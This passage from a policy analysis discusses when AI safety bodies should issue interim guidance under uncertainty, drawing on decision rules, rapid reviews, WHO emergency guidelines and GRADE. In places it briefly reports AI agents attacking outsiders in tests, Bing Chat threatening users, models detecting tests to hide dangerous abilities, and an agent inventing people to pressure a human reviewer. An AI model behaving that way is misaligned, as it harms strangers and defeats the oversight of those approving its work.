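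The British writer David Collingridge described another problem with delay in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on it that change has become slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. A firm installing its first agent can restrict the agent's access in an afternoon. Two years later, when the agent places orders, answers complaints and updates the accounts, the same restriction may require three departments to change how they work. Even if the study arrives on time, the advice based on it will be harder and more expensive to carry out.

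Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct when they prove wrong. The same test applies to interim guidance, because a firm that has trained its staff and written its contracts around an early recommendation may be as reluctant to drop it as to drop the technology.

### A rule for issuing or waiting

None of these calculations includes the issuer's credibility, which a body without legal powers depends on. The rule below adds it, but its numbers are invented for illustration, so it can't support a precise verdict.

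Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, L the harm the advice would prevent if it is, and c the burden of complying, which falls on users either way. T is the trust the issuing body loses if its advice proves needless, and S is the trust it loses if it says nothing and harm follows. L, c, T and S are all in the same units.

If the body issues advice, its expected result is pL − c − (1 − p)T. If it stays silent, it expects to lose pS through damaged trust. Subtracting the result of silence from the result of issuing gives the condition for issuing now:

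pL − c − (1 − p)T + pS > 0

With p = 0.2, L = 100, c = 10 and S = 20, the left side is 20 − 10 − 0.8T + 4, or 14 − 0.8T. Issuing therefore pays if T is below 17.5. In this example the body should speak even though the hazard is probably not real, as long as a needless warning would cost it slightly less trust than a harmful silence. The limit on T changes quickly with p:

| Chance that the hazard is real (p) | Issuing pays if T is below |
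|---|---|
| 0.05 | No value of T |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 37.1 |
| 0.5 | 100 |

The advice is not worth its compliance cost if the hazard has only a 5 per cent chance of being real, even if a false alarm would not damage trust. If the chance is 50 per cent, the body should issue the advice unless a false alarm would do as much harm as the hazard itself.

The rule can also be rearranged to give the lowest p at which issuing is worthwhile, (c + T) ÷ (L + S + T). This form suits deep uncertainty better, because the body only has to judge whether the probability is above that threshold, without estimating it exactly. With T = 10 and the other values unchanged, the threshold is 20 ÷ 130, or about 15 per cent. But if experts cannot agree on whether the harm would be 30 or 300, the threshold could be anywhere from 33 to 6 per cent. The body may then learn more from research into how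 bad the harm would be than from research into how likely it is.

Costs that users cannot recover make the condition harder to meet. Suppose compliance also requires a one-time purchase costing K, such as monitoring software that the firm will not otherwise need. If K is 5, issuing is worthwhile only when T is below 11.25. If K is 14 or more, issuing is never worthwhile at p = 0.2.

The comparison so far has been with permanent silence, but a body can also wait for a study and issue the advice only if the hazard is real. Suppose that a quarter of the harm and a quarter of the ordinary compliance cost would fall before the study is ready, and that the body would still lose the full S if harm came first. Issuing now then averts an expected 5 of harm and 4 of lost trust, and costs 2.5 in compliance. If the hazard is not real, issuing now also wastes K and loses T. If it is real, K is not wasted,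 because firms would have to buy the software eventually anyway. Issuing now therefore pays if 6.5 − 0.8(K + T) is above 0, so K and T together must be below about 8.1. A study that will soon be ready is a strong reason to hold back expensive advice, but a much weaker reason to hold back advice that firms can follow at no cost and later drop.

The rule assumes that people follow the advice and that the advice works, so a realistic L would be smaller. It also treats T and S as fixed. These are the hardest quantities to estimate, and the experiments on false alarms and reversals are relevant to both. A body can probably reduce T by making clear that its advice is provisional, and S may depend on timing. Once AISI had published its account of the July incident, it was public knowledge that the British authorities were aware of the danger, and the NCSC would have struggled to explain further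 silence if a company's agent had then attacked someone.

### The case for speaking early

People who want early action on AI must first show that serious harm could arrive before good evidence of it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that major engineering failures often happen this way, with a system working well for years and then failing suddenly. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and in their account that record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

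However, one can tell such a story about any technology, including the many that never failed badly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. This objection is stronger against predictions of a global catastrophe than against advice on today's agents, because agents had already attacked outsiders during tests at two organisations by the time the NCSC published its advice.

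The advocates also need to show that waiting would not solve the problem. Casper and colleagues give several reasons why evidence about AI is likely to remain incomplete and biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat, an assistant it released in February 2023 that sometimes threatened users. Subtle effects on society are harder to measure than a model's test scores, so researchers study them less. AI companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who would have to find the harms. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

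These are good reasons not to treat an absence of evidence as evidence of safety, but they do not show how large the hidden danger is. Bias can also run in the other direction, since a researcher who specialises in AI risk has something to gain from finding it. Organisations do not hide everything either, as AISI and OpenAI showed in 2026. A safety body should probably raise its estimate of p somewhat to allow for what companies conceal, but it should not pick a figure to justify the advice it already wants to give.

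Perhaps the most important question is whether regulators can act early without imposing much burden. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, documenting how to shut them down, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, by their count, the UK had adopted only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

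Casper and colleagues describe the worst result of a registration rule as some unnecessary paperwork, and for registration that seems right. Some of their other proposals, such as independent risk assessments, cost much more. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. But they are writing about developers of the most advanced models, whereas the NCSC's advice on agents was for ordinary organisations, which may have nobody to carry out an assessment. For these organisations, process advice that is cheap to follow would be something like keeping a log of what the agent does. A firm could start within days, and the log would be useful evidence if anything went wrong.

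Early advice is also defensible only if the issuer can and will correct it. In practice, this is the weakest part of the case for issuing early. The UK government, for example, promised to update its 2023 list but gave no date. Advice that stays in place after the reason for it has gone still costs its readers c every year, but the rule above counts c only once.

Together, these claims support early recommendations that impose little burden, are easy to withdraw and are likely to produce information, but they do not justify strict advice. A body that wanted to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, as the six agencies did in May 2026, would need either a higher estimate of the danger or evidence that firms lose little by holding back.

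### The case for waiting

The call to wait became prominent in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The newsletter Transformer observed at the time that many of those asking for "evidence-based policy" also doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic.

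Their reasoning does not depend on that doubt, though. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, advice aimed at chatbots burdens their users and protects nobody. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of L in the rule, and a body that counts all harm involving AI will overestimate how much its advice can prevent. The concept is less helpful for agents that act on their own initiative. An older program would not have invented several people to put pressure on a stranger, so almost all of that danger is new.

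Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors put the case more carefully in 2024. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues complained that the group's proposed next steps, such as drawing up a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been completed. They also pointed out that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose, including a vice-presidency at Meta. Readers were entitled to know about these affiliations, which are a reason to examine the argument closely but do not make it wrong.

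The two camps have since moved closer together. In 2025 Bommasani and the same co-authors, joined by three others, addressed the evidence dilemma and concluded that policymakers should not remain idle. This time they disclosed their business ties. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure by developers, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers. Much of this overlaps with the 15 proposals of Casper and colleagues. Bommasani's group also favoured "if-then" plans, in which people who disagree about when a danger will appear agree in advance on what to do if it does.

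Both groups cite the tobacco industry, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". But the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already existed, since the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Evidence about AI agents in ordinary use really is missing, so asking for more can be fair. The way to tell a fair request from a delaying tactic is to ask what evidence would be enough and who is collecting it.

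A demand for scientific consensus is much harder to meet than a demand for evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines consensus as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He found no established process for reaching it on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, create one. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has produced six full assessments in 37 years. That pace may be right for the climate, but a safety body that waited for a comparable process on AI agents would be giving advice about models that nobody had used for years. The climate panel also publishes disagreements its experts cannot resolve and uses fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, and these practices would be useful much sooner.

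Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in their November 2026 essay, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They do not argue for delaying safety advice, but a reader could conclude that it should be delayed, because less harm occurs while researchers collect evidence if organisations adopt agents slowly. This reasoning is plausible for gradual effects such as job losses, but much less so for the kind of incident that AISI reported, since one careless operator with one agent can harm a stranger however slowly everyone else adopts the technology.

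Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central to managing AI risk. By recommending resilience measures, a safety body can issue guidance early without first settling the argument about probabilities. Advice to keep tested backups, for example, is useful if agents prove dangerous, and also if they prove harmless and the next attacker is human. Such advice is therefore unlikely to prove needless, so the expected loss of trust from issuing it is small.

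Xavier's proposal for public institutions is similar. They would act on the best available evidence, state what they do not know, monitor the results, and revise their controls, with reviews every three or six months. He also rejects broad restrictions based on speculation alone. Xavier has not tested the scheme in a real institution, and it would require staff that many public bodies lack. Still, it fits what each camp says it wants, since early action stays modest and stricter measures require stronger grounds.

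Which measures count as "highly committal" is still disputed. The NCSC's August post was not binding, so by Bommasani's standard it needed only modest evidence. But if large buyers made compliance a condition of purchase, precautions based on early experiments would become binding on suppliers without any decision by the NCSC. An issuer that publishes guidance based on thin evidence therefore has some reason to tell buyers, as well as users, how provisional that guidance is.

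## How rapid reviews gather evidence in days or weeks

A safety body that decides to issue advice early still has to find out what researchers already know. The most thorough method is a *systematic review*, in which a team looks for every relevant study, judges how far to trust each one and combines the results, following a plan fixed in advance. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) cites an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication for such reviews. The NCSC, by contrast, issued its interim advice in 23 days. A rapid review follows the same steps as a full review, in the same order, but shortens some of them.

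### The steps and the shortcuts

A full review starts with a precise question. For a medical treatment, reviewers usually specify the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes (PICO). Before seeing any results, they write a protocol that states what kinds of study will count, so they can't later drop a study because they dislike its result. An information specialist, often a librarian, searches several databases. The team also looks for *grey literature*, material published outside journals, such as government reports.

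Two people independently read every title and abstract, then the full text of each study that still looks relevant. They extract the data and assess each study's *risk of bias*, which is the chance that a flaw in its design or conduct distorted the result. If the studies are similar enough, the team pools their results statistically in a *meta-analysis*. Finally, the team rates the certainty of the combined evidence.

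Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, has set out which of these steps a team may shorten. *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) makes 24 recommendations and limits a rapid review to six months. The main shortcuts are as follows.

| Step | Full review | Rapid review | Error risked |
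|---|---|---|---|
| Question | All important interventions and outcomes | Few interventions, at most seven outcomes | Overlooking a harm that nobody asked about |
| Search | Many databases, grey literature, all languages | At least two databases, little grey literature, usually English only | Missing studies, especially unpublished ones |
| Screening | Two people read every record | Two people read about 20 per cent, then one continues if they agreed well | Rejecting relevant studies |
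| Data extraction | Two people work independently | One person extracts, another checks the key figures | Mistakes in the unchecked data |
| Risk of bias | Two people assess independently | One person assesses the main outcomes, another checks | Trusting a flawed study |
| Certainty | Ratings for all important outcomes | Ratings for the main comparison and critical outcomes | No warning about weak evidence on the rest |

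Garritty and colleagues discourage teams from leaving out the risk-of-bias assessment altogether, because readers need it to interpret the results. They also want each review to state its shortcuts and how these might have affected the findings. They label each of their own recommendations as based on evidence or on expert opinion. The 20 per cent rule for screening, for example, comes from their own experience.

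The Cochrane group rushed out an interim version of its guidance in 2020 as COVID-19 spread. Evaluators then examined 128 rapid reviews, conducted 20 interviews, and found that many reviewers had ignored some recommendations, such as having a second specialist check the search. The group clarified its wording and published the replacement in 2024. Few issuers of interim guidance check so carefully whether anyone followed it, but four years would be far too long to wait for revised advice on AI agents.

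### What the shortcuts lose

Using one screener instead of two cuts screening time by about 60 per cent, but it also misses more relevant studies. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, cite a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3 per cent. These losses add to those from other shortcuts. If a shortened search finds 90 per cent of the relevant studies and a single screener wrongly rejects 13 per cent of those, the review includes about 78 per cent of the relevant studies (0.90 × 0.87).

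Adding people can also speed up a review. Online volunteers who screened records for Cochrane's COVID-19 rapid reviews finished each task in about 48 hours and wrongly rejected only 4 of 109 relevant studies, according to *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*.

A missing study matters only if it would have changed the answer. Marshall and colleagues tested how often search shortcuts change the answer by removing the studies each shortcut would have missed from 2,512 Cochrane reviews. They then recalculated each main result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without the treatment. Searching only PubMed, a free medical database, changed the results least. It changed the odds ratio by at least 5 per cent, or left no usable data, in 19 per cent of reviews, and changed it by at least 20 per cent, or left no usable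 data, in about 10 per cent. Searching only the last five years left about half of the reviews with no usable data. Using only the largest trial changed the odds ratio by at least 30 per cent in a third of reviews.

In a survey that Marshall and colleagues cite, guideline developers and policymakers said they would typically accept a 10 per cent risk of a wrong answer. The risk from searching only PubMed comes close to that limit, but the simulation assumed that reviewers would find and correctly select every relevant study there, and in practice they would miss some.

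A number can change without changing a review's conclusion, so other researchers have compared conclusions directly. *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (2018) describes a test of 14 shortened searches on 60 Cochrane reviews. Researchers asked the original reviewers whether the reduced evidence would have changed their conclusions, and it would have in 8 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on the search. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* reports closer agreement between Scottish rapid reviews of medicines and fuller reviews by NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England, with similar main conclusions in 20 of 21 cases. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* recounts a complete disagreement, in which a rapid review found potato peel effective for treating burns and a systematic review covering the same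 dates found that it was not.

How closely a rapid review matches a full one seems to depend heavily on the subject. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) had three people each carry out rapid reviews on three topics that Cochrane teams were also reviewing. On the two cancer treatments, all six rapid reviews supported the same conclusions as the full ones, although with less certainty for one treatment. On the third topic, whether giving poor people cash improves their health, only one of the three rapid reviews supported the Cochrane conclusion, and the other two had too little information for any conclusion. The shortened search had found just 7 of the 21 relevant studies, because the rest were grey literature or in journals that PubMed does not index. Much of the evidence on AI agents is also outside journals,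 so a safety body should expect results more like those for cash payments.

### AI-assisted reviews

Software may save time without making reviewers skip as much of the literature. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (October 2026) described a system in which AI agents search for studies, screen them, extract the data and draft recommendations. At several steps, two agents do the same work separately, and the system refers disagreements to a human expert. Experts also approve the question at the start and the recommendation at the end.

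The researchers first tried GUIDE on 12 questions about eye care that NICE had already answered. GUIDE found 89 per cent of the studies NICE had used, and its recommendations agreed with NICE's on 11 of the 12 questions. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of an expert's time. NICE's answers could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers added six questions from guidelines that NICE published after that data ended. GUIDE found 88 per cent of the studies for these, and its recommendations were in the same direction as NICE's on all six.

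They then used GUIDE to update a real 2017 recommendation against offering multifocal lenses to cataract patients. This took 192 minutes, compared with 23 days for a separate team working without GUIDE. Both updates concluded that surgeons should now consider the lenses. Fifteen outside specialists, who did not know which version was which, rated GUIDE's 3.73 out of 5 on average and the human team's 3.87.

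The saving is impressive, but some of it came from replacing people in the final discussion. An eight-member committee spent three days on the human team's recommendation. GUIDE's panel also had eight members, but six were AI agents, including a "virtual patient". A simulated patient cannot report what real patients want, and a safety body that simulated the firms it advises might miss that they could not carry out its advice. Fifteen raters are also too few to show that the two versions were equally good.

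GUIDE's checks can also miss errors. On 20 further questions from other branches of medicine, it extracted only 81 per cent of the data correctly, and the errors were omissions. The system alerts experts when its two agents disagree, so they get no alert if both agents miss the same number. It also has no module for weighing costs. In *Rapid Reviews*, Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit (2026) advise caution with language models and recommend that people verify the output. A safety body has another reason to be careful, because it might be using a company's model to appraise evidence about that company's products. Having a second company's model repeat the work could reduce this problem.

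### WHO's three classes of guideline

The World Health Organization (WHO) chooses its method based on how urgent the need is. *Meeting public health needs in emergencies* (Norris, 2018) describes three classes of guideline.

| Class | Planned time | Evidence | Checks before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 months to 2 years | Full systematic reviews | Peer review and approval by WHO's Guidelines Review Committee |
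| Rapid advice | 1 to 3 months | Rapid reviews of narrow questions | Limited peer review, faster approval |
| Emergency interim | Days to 3 or 4 weeks | Existing reviews, indirect evidence, expert opinion | Limited peer review, committee comments within 24 hours but no formal approval |

The range of one to three months comes from WHO's handbook, while Norris gives two to three. *Development of rapid guidelines* (Kowalski, Morgan and colleagues, 2018) found that eight of WHO's rapid guidelines had taken longer, between 5 and 12 months, with a median of 8.5. The NCSC's August post was quick enough for the emergency class.

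WHO staff disagree about whether urgent guidelines need peer review. For *Development of rapid guidelines*, Florez, Morgan and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten WHO guideline developers. Two thought peer review could be skipped, and one explained that in a real emergency the best experts would already be on the panel, leaving nobody to review the guideline. But people who helped write a recommendation are badly placed to notice its faults, and a useful reviewer need not be a leading expert. A nurse could point out that a ward has no room for the isolation procedure the panel wants. Norris, Sawin and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of emergency guidelines issued by the World Health Organization*, add that peer review can take only days if an organisation has reviewers ready.

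WHO also requires its interim guidelines to carry a "review-by" date. This commits WHO to more than the AI bodies promised in 2026, although the guidelines don't expire on that date.

### The record in emergencies

Norris and colleagues found 175 documents that WHO published during four outbreaks: H1N1 influenza in 2009, H7N9 influenza and the coronavirus disease MERS in 2013, and Ebola from 2014 to 2016. They classed the 87 that made their own recommendations as guidelines. Two assessors scored each guideline with AGREE II, a 23-item checklist that is the most widely used measure of guideline quality.

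Only six guidelines cited a systematic or rapid review, and only three had the approval of WHO's own committee. Fifteen gave a date for expiry or updating. The article's abstract reports no external peer review, but its detailed results list 13 guidelines that had some. Health workers could easily understand what WHO wanted them to do, but had little means of checking why. Median scores across the outbreaks ranged from 78 to 89 per cent for clarity and from 5 to 13 per cent for rigour of development.

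Urgency explains only part of this. The Ebola guidelines appeared on average 178 days after WHO first graded the emergency in Sierra Leone. Some dealt with needs that arose later, such as the care of survivors, but six months is long enough for a rapid review.

Dagens, Sigfrid and colleagues (2020), in *Scope, quality, and inclusivity of clinical guidelines*, found similar weaknesses early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used a rapid review, in which one person screened the titles and a second checked a tenth of the rejected ones. Of the 18 COVID-19 guidelines they found by mid-March 2020, none reported a systematic review or showed signs of external review before release. The guidelines' scores for rigour ranged from 10 to 76 per cent.

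Most national guidelines drew on WHO's, and WHO had based its own on earlier advice about MERS. Because many countries were repeating one source, their agreement was weak confirmation. Where countries differed, readers often could not tell why. France recommended a combination of two HIV drugs as the first choice for patients in intensive care, while Germany found too little data to recommend any antiviral.

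A low AGREE II score does not show that the advice was wrong. The checklist mainly assesses how a guideline was developed and reported, so a panel that weighed the evidence well but did not record how it did so would score badly. It was also designed for guidelines written without time pressure. Kowalski and colleagues found a median rigour score of 71 per cent for WHO's slower rapid guidelines and 10 per cent for the "interim guidance" of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which usually ran to less than three pages and did not describe its methods. More time probably helps, but some of the missing items, such as the contributors' names and financial interests, would have taken very little time to include.

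Dagens and colleagues propose that issuers treat every emergency guideline as a living one, with a published timetable for revision, and grade the strength of their recommendations by an open method. They also propose that outsiders assess each guideline with a tool such as AGREE II, so that issuers can correct its weaknesses in the next version. This assessment can follow publication, so it need not delay urgent advice. The study did not test whether the proposals lead to better advice, and all three need staff, who are scarce in an emergency. Norris recalls that during the Ebola outbreak, experts understandably put treating patients ahead of writing guidelines.

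### An AI question, step by step

Suppose a safety body has three weeks to find out whether human approval of each action reduces harmful errors by AI agents. It could narrow the population to agents with access to a company's email and files. The intervention would be a person approving every action, and the comparator would be approval only for risky actions, such as payments and deletions. The outcomes should include the harmful actions that get through, the staff time spent on approvals, and a harm that approval itself could cause if staff stop reading the requests and approve everything.

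The team would search computer science indexes and collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review), because medical databases would be of little use. It would also have to give grey literature much more time than a rapid review normally allows. Developers publish *system cards* describing the tests they ran on new models, but they choose the tests and what to report. Evaluations published by government institutes can show how often agents misbehave under test conditions. Incident reports describe real failures but rarely include how many agents were running without trouble, so the team could not use them to calculate a failure rate.

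Including older studies as indirect evidence is better than setting a date limit, which might leave almost nothing to review. Reviewers may learn little about current models from a study of a two-year-old one, so for each older study they should consider whether newer models would make approval easier or harder. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, for example, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for a person to spot.

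Before screening, the team would have to decide whether a second AI system that checks the first counts as "human approval". It should not, though studies of such systems may be worth listing separately. Cochrane's tools for assessing bias are designed for health care studies, so the team would need to add some questions of its own, such as whether the approvers had a normal workload, whether the agent could detect that it was in a test, and whether the company that sells the agent ran the study. Unless several studies used similar agents and tasks, the team should describe the results without pooling them.

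GUIDE offers indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues repeated their 12 eye-care questions with no experts and a single agent at each step, running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The system found 80 per cent of NICE's studies, down from 89 per cent, and the accuracy of its data extraction fell from 98 to 85 per cent. The agent sometimes judged a trial's method of assigning patients to be sound merely because the description included the word "sealed", whereas experts noticed that important details were missing.

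This is only weak evidence for human oversight. The researchers removed the experts and the paired agents together, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from losing the experts. The experts had also stepped in mainly at set points or when the system flagged a problem, rather than approving every action. The errors were misreadings of medical papers, which do less immediate damage than deleting a database.

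AISI's July incident adds a single case, in which the maintainer prevented harm by refusing the agent's code. But the agent used invented people, which suggests that a capable agent may try to manipulate whoever has to approve its work.

If the search found nothing more direct, the team could report with low certainty that human review probably catches some errors, and say that it cannot usefully estimate how many harmful actions approval would stop. It should add that neither source shows whether people stay attentive when an agent sends them hundreds of requests a day. A body could still advise firms to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, since this takes little staff time, but the case for requiring it for every action would be much weaker.

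## Labelling the certainty of evidence and the strength of advice

A review team that finds only thin evidence on human approval of AI agents must explain that uncertainty to managers who won't read the review. The most widely used method for this in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Researchers and guideline writers began developing it in 2000, and more than 110 organisations now endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. A panel using GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation separately, and publishes both ratings.

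### How GRADE rates evidence

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) defines four levels of certainty. Reviewers can pair each level with a standard phrase, as *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* illustrates.

| Certainty | Meaning | Standard phrase |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | The treatment "reduces" the risk |
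| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | It "probably reduces" the risk |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | It "may reduce" the risk |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | The effects are "very uncertain" |

The starting level of certainty depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high because treatment is assigned by chance, so the groups should be alike in other respects. Evidence from studies without random assignment starts at low because the people who received the treatment may have been healthier to begin with.

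The panel can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons: flaws in study design or conduct, unexplained conflicts between results, indirect evidence, too little data for a precise estimate, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. It can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely flaws would have hidden the effect rather than exaggerated it.

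Good trials had found that antiviral drugs work against seasonal flu, but a panel advising on avian flu thought the new virus might respond much less to them. It therefore lowered its rating of the evidence by two levels for indirectness, from high to low. A safety body could likewise lower its rating of results from an earlier AI model, and lower it further when the newer model's abilities are very different.

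GRADE has no separate level for expert opinion. Schünemann and colleagues regard such opinion as an interpretation of evidence, and want panels to describe the studies or experience behind it. By that standard, a safety body that relies on its own experiments should report what it tried and what happened.

Evidence from studies without a comparison group is usually rated very low certainty, because nobody can tell what would have happened without the treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception for harms that occur almost only in people who had the treatment, and this exception could be important for AI agents. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Hardly anyone suffers these injuries in a given month without the procedure, so the study provides high-certainty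 evidence of harm even without a comparison group.

Likewise, an agent cannot delete the files of an office that has no agent. A large register of ordinary deployments that recorded every failure could therefore establish a failure rate without a randomised trial. (It would not show whether agents do more damage than the staff they replace.)

Panels rate the evidence for each outcome separately, and the overall rating is normally the lowest rating for any outcome they consider critical. For example, trials provide good evidence that preventive antibiotics reduce infections in intensive care, but the evidence on whether they increase bacterial resistance is much weaker. A panel that considers resistance critical has to rate the evidence low overall, while one that considers it important but not critical can rate the same evidence high. Because the overall rating depends partly on which outcomes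 the panel considers critical, readers also need to see the rating for each outcome.

### Why strength needs its own label

A recommendation is strong when the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms and burdens, or the reverse, for nearly everyone it advises. It is conditional, or "weak" in older documents, when the balance is less clear and many people could reasonably choose differently. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* sums up the difference as "just do it" against "consider the circumstances". A hospital may judge its doctors by whether they follow a strong recommendation, but a conditional one requires a conversation with each patient. Similarly, a large buyer of AI systems could reasonably write strong advice into its contracts but should leave suppliers some choice about conditional advice.

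When panels decide how strongly to recommend a treatment, they consider the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits and harms, the cost, and how much people's values differ. In one advanced form of lung cancer, high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months but causes more side effects. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would refuse it, so a panel may make only a conditional recommendation. If the panel combined the certainty of the evidence and the strength of its advice in a single grade of "A", doctors might take the quality of the trials as a reason to treat everyone.

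The opposite mismatch, strong advice based on weak evidence, is more relevant to interim guidance. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* explains that WHO strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian flu despite low-certainty evidence, because the disease killed many patients and doctors had no effective alternative. A single grade of "C" would have hidden how firmly WHO wanted doctors to act. GRADE allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in five situations.

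| Situation | Strong advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to life, possible benefit | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian flu |
| Uncertain benefit, clear harm or very high cost | Against it | Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer |
| Apparently equal benefits, one option clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of stomach removal for an early lymphoma linked to bacteria |
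| Clearly equal benefits, one option possibly more harmful | Against that option | ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in pregnancy |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

According to Schünemann and colleagues, in all of these cases the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved its advice misguided. This is stricter than the minimax regret rule, under which even the chosen option may carry a large regret. A frightening danger alone does not meet the test. For the life-threatening case, MAGICapp's table also specifies that side effects should not be prohibitive and that the extra cost should be small relative to the benefit. A safety body therefore could not use this exception to recommend a ruinously expensive precaution merely because AI might be catastrophic.

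When evidence is too thin to support a decision for or against a treatment, a panel can recommend using it only in research, provided that further study is likely to reduce the uncertainty and is worth its cost. For AI, a panel could similarly advise firms to let agents make payments only in monitored trials that report their results, so that firms can learn from the trials without taking the full risk.

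### How often panels overuse the exceptions

Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence far more often than the exceptions justify. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined 456 graded recommendations from WHO. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of those were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* found that only 25 of the 160 fitted an exception and that 73 should have been conditional.

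Later studies repeated the check on other guidelines. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined Irish national guidelines. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* compared guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine with guidelines that used GRADE.

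| Guidelines | Strong recommendations on weak evidence | Number that fitted an exception |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, to 2012 | 160 | 25 (16%) |
| American, heart disease | 232 | 26 (11%) |
| American, cancer | 122 | 40 (33%) |
| Irish national | 78 | 55 (71%) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 504 | 19 (4%) |
| Comparison group using GRADE | 104 | 91 (88%) |

(The Irish figure leaves out another 18 strong recommendations for which the panels had no studies at all.)

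A panel's method seems to affect how often it gives strong advice on weak evidence. In the heart guidelines, panels that relied on expert consensus labelled 58 per cent of their recommendations based on low-quality evidence as strong, compared with 38 per cent for panels using an evidence-based approach. This is relevant to safety bodies because much of their advice comes from expert consensus.

The figures probably exaggerate the problem, however. One strong recommendation that Yao and colleagues classed as inappropriate was that doctors calculate and discuss a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure. Hardly anyone seems likely to regret doing that. The Irish recommendations that fitted no exception were mostly about local procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. Researchers are unlikely to run trials on those. GRADE lets panels publish obvious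 good practice in a separate category, without a rating. A safety body could do the same with advice such as naming the person responsible for each agent.

This still leaves the 73 WHO recommendations that should have been conditional. Alexander (2015) found that WHO panel members' reasons for departing from GRADE included politics and doubts about the value of conditional advice. Chong and colleagues note that countries have adopted WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. Each panel therefore has a reason to choose "strong", but if all of them do, readers can no longer tell which advice is firm. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, restates the rule that advice based on low-certainty evidence should be conditional except in special circumstances.

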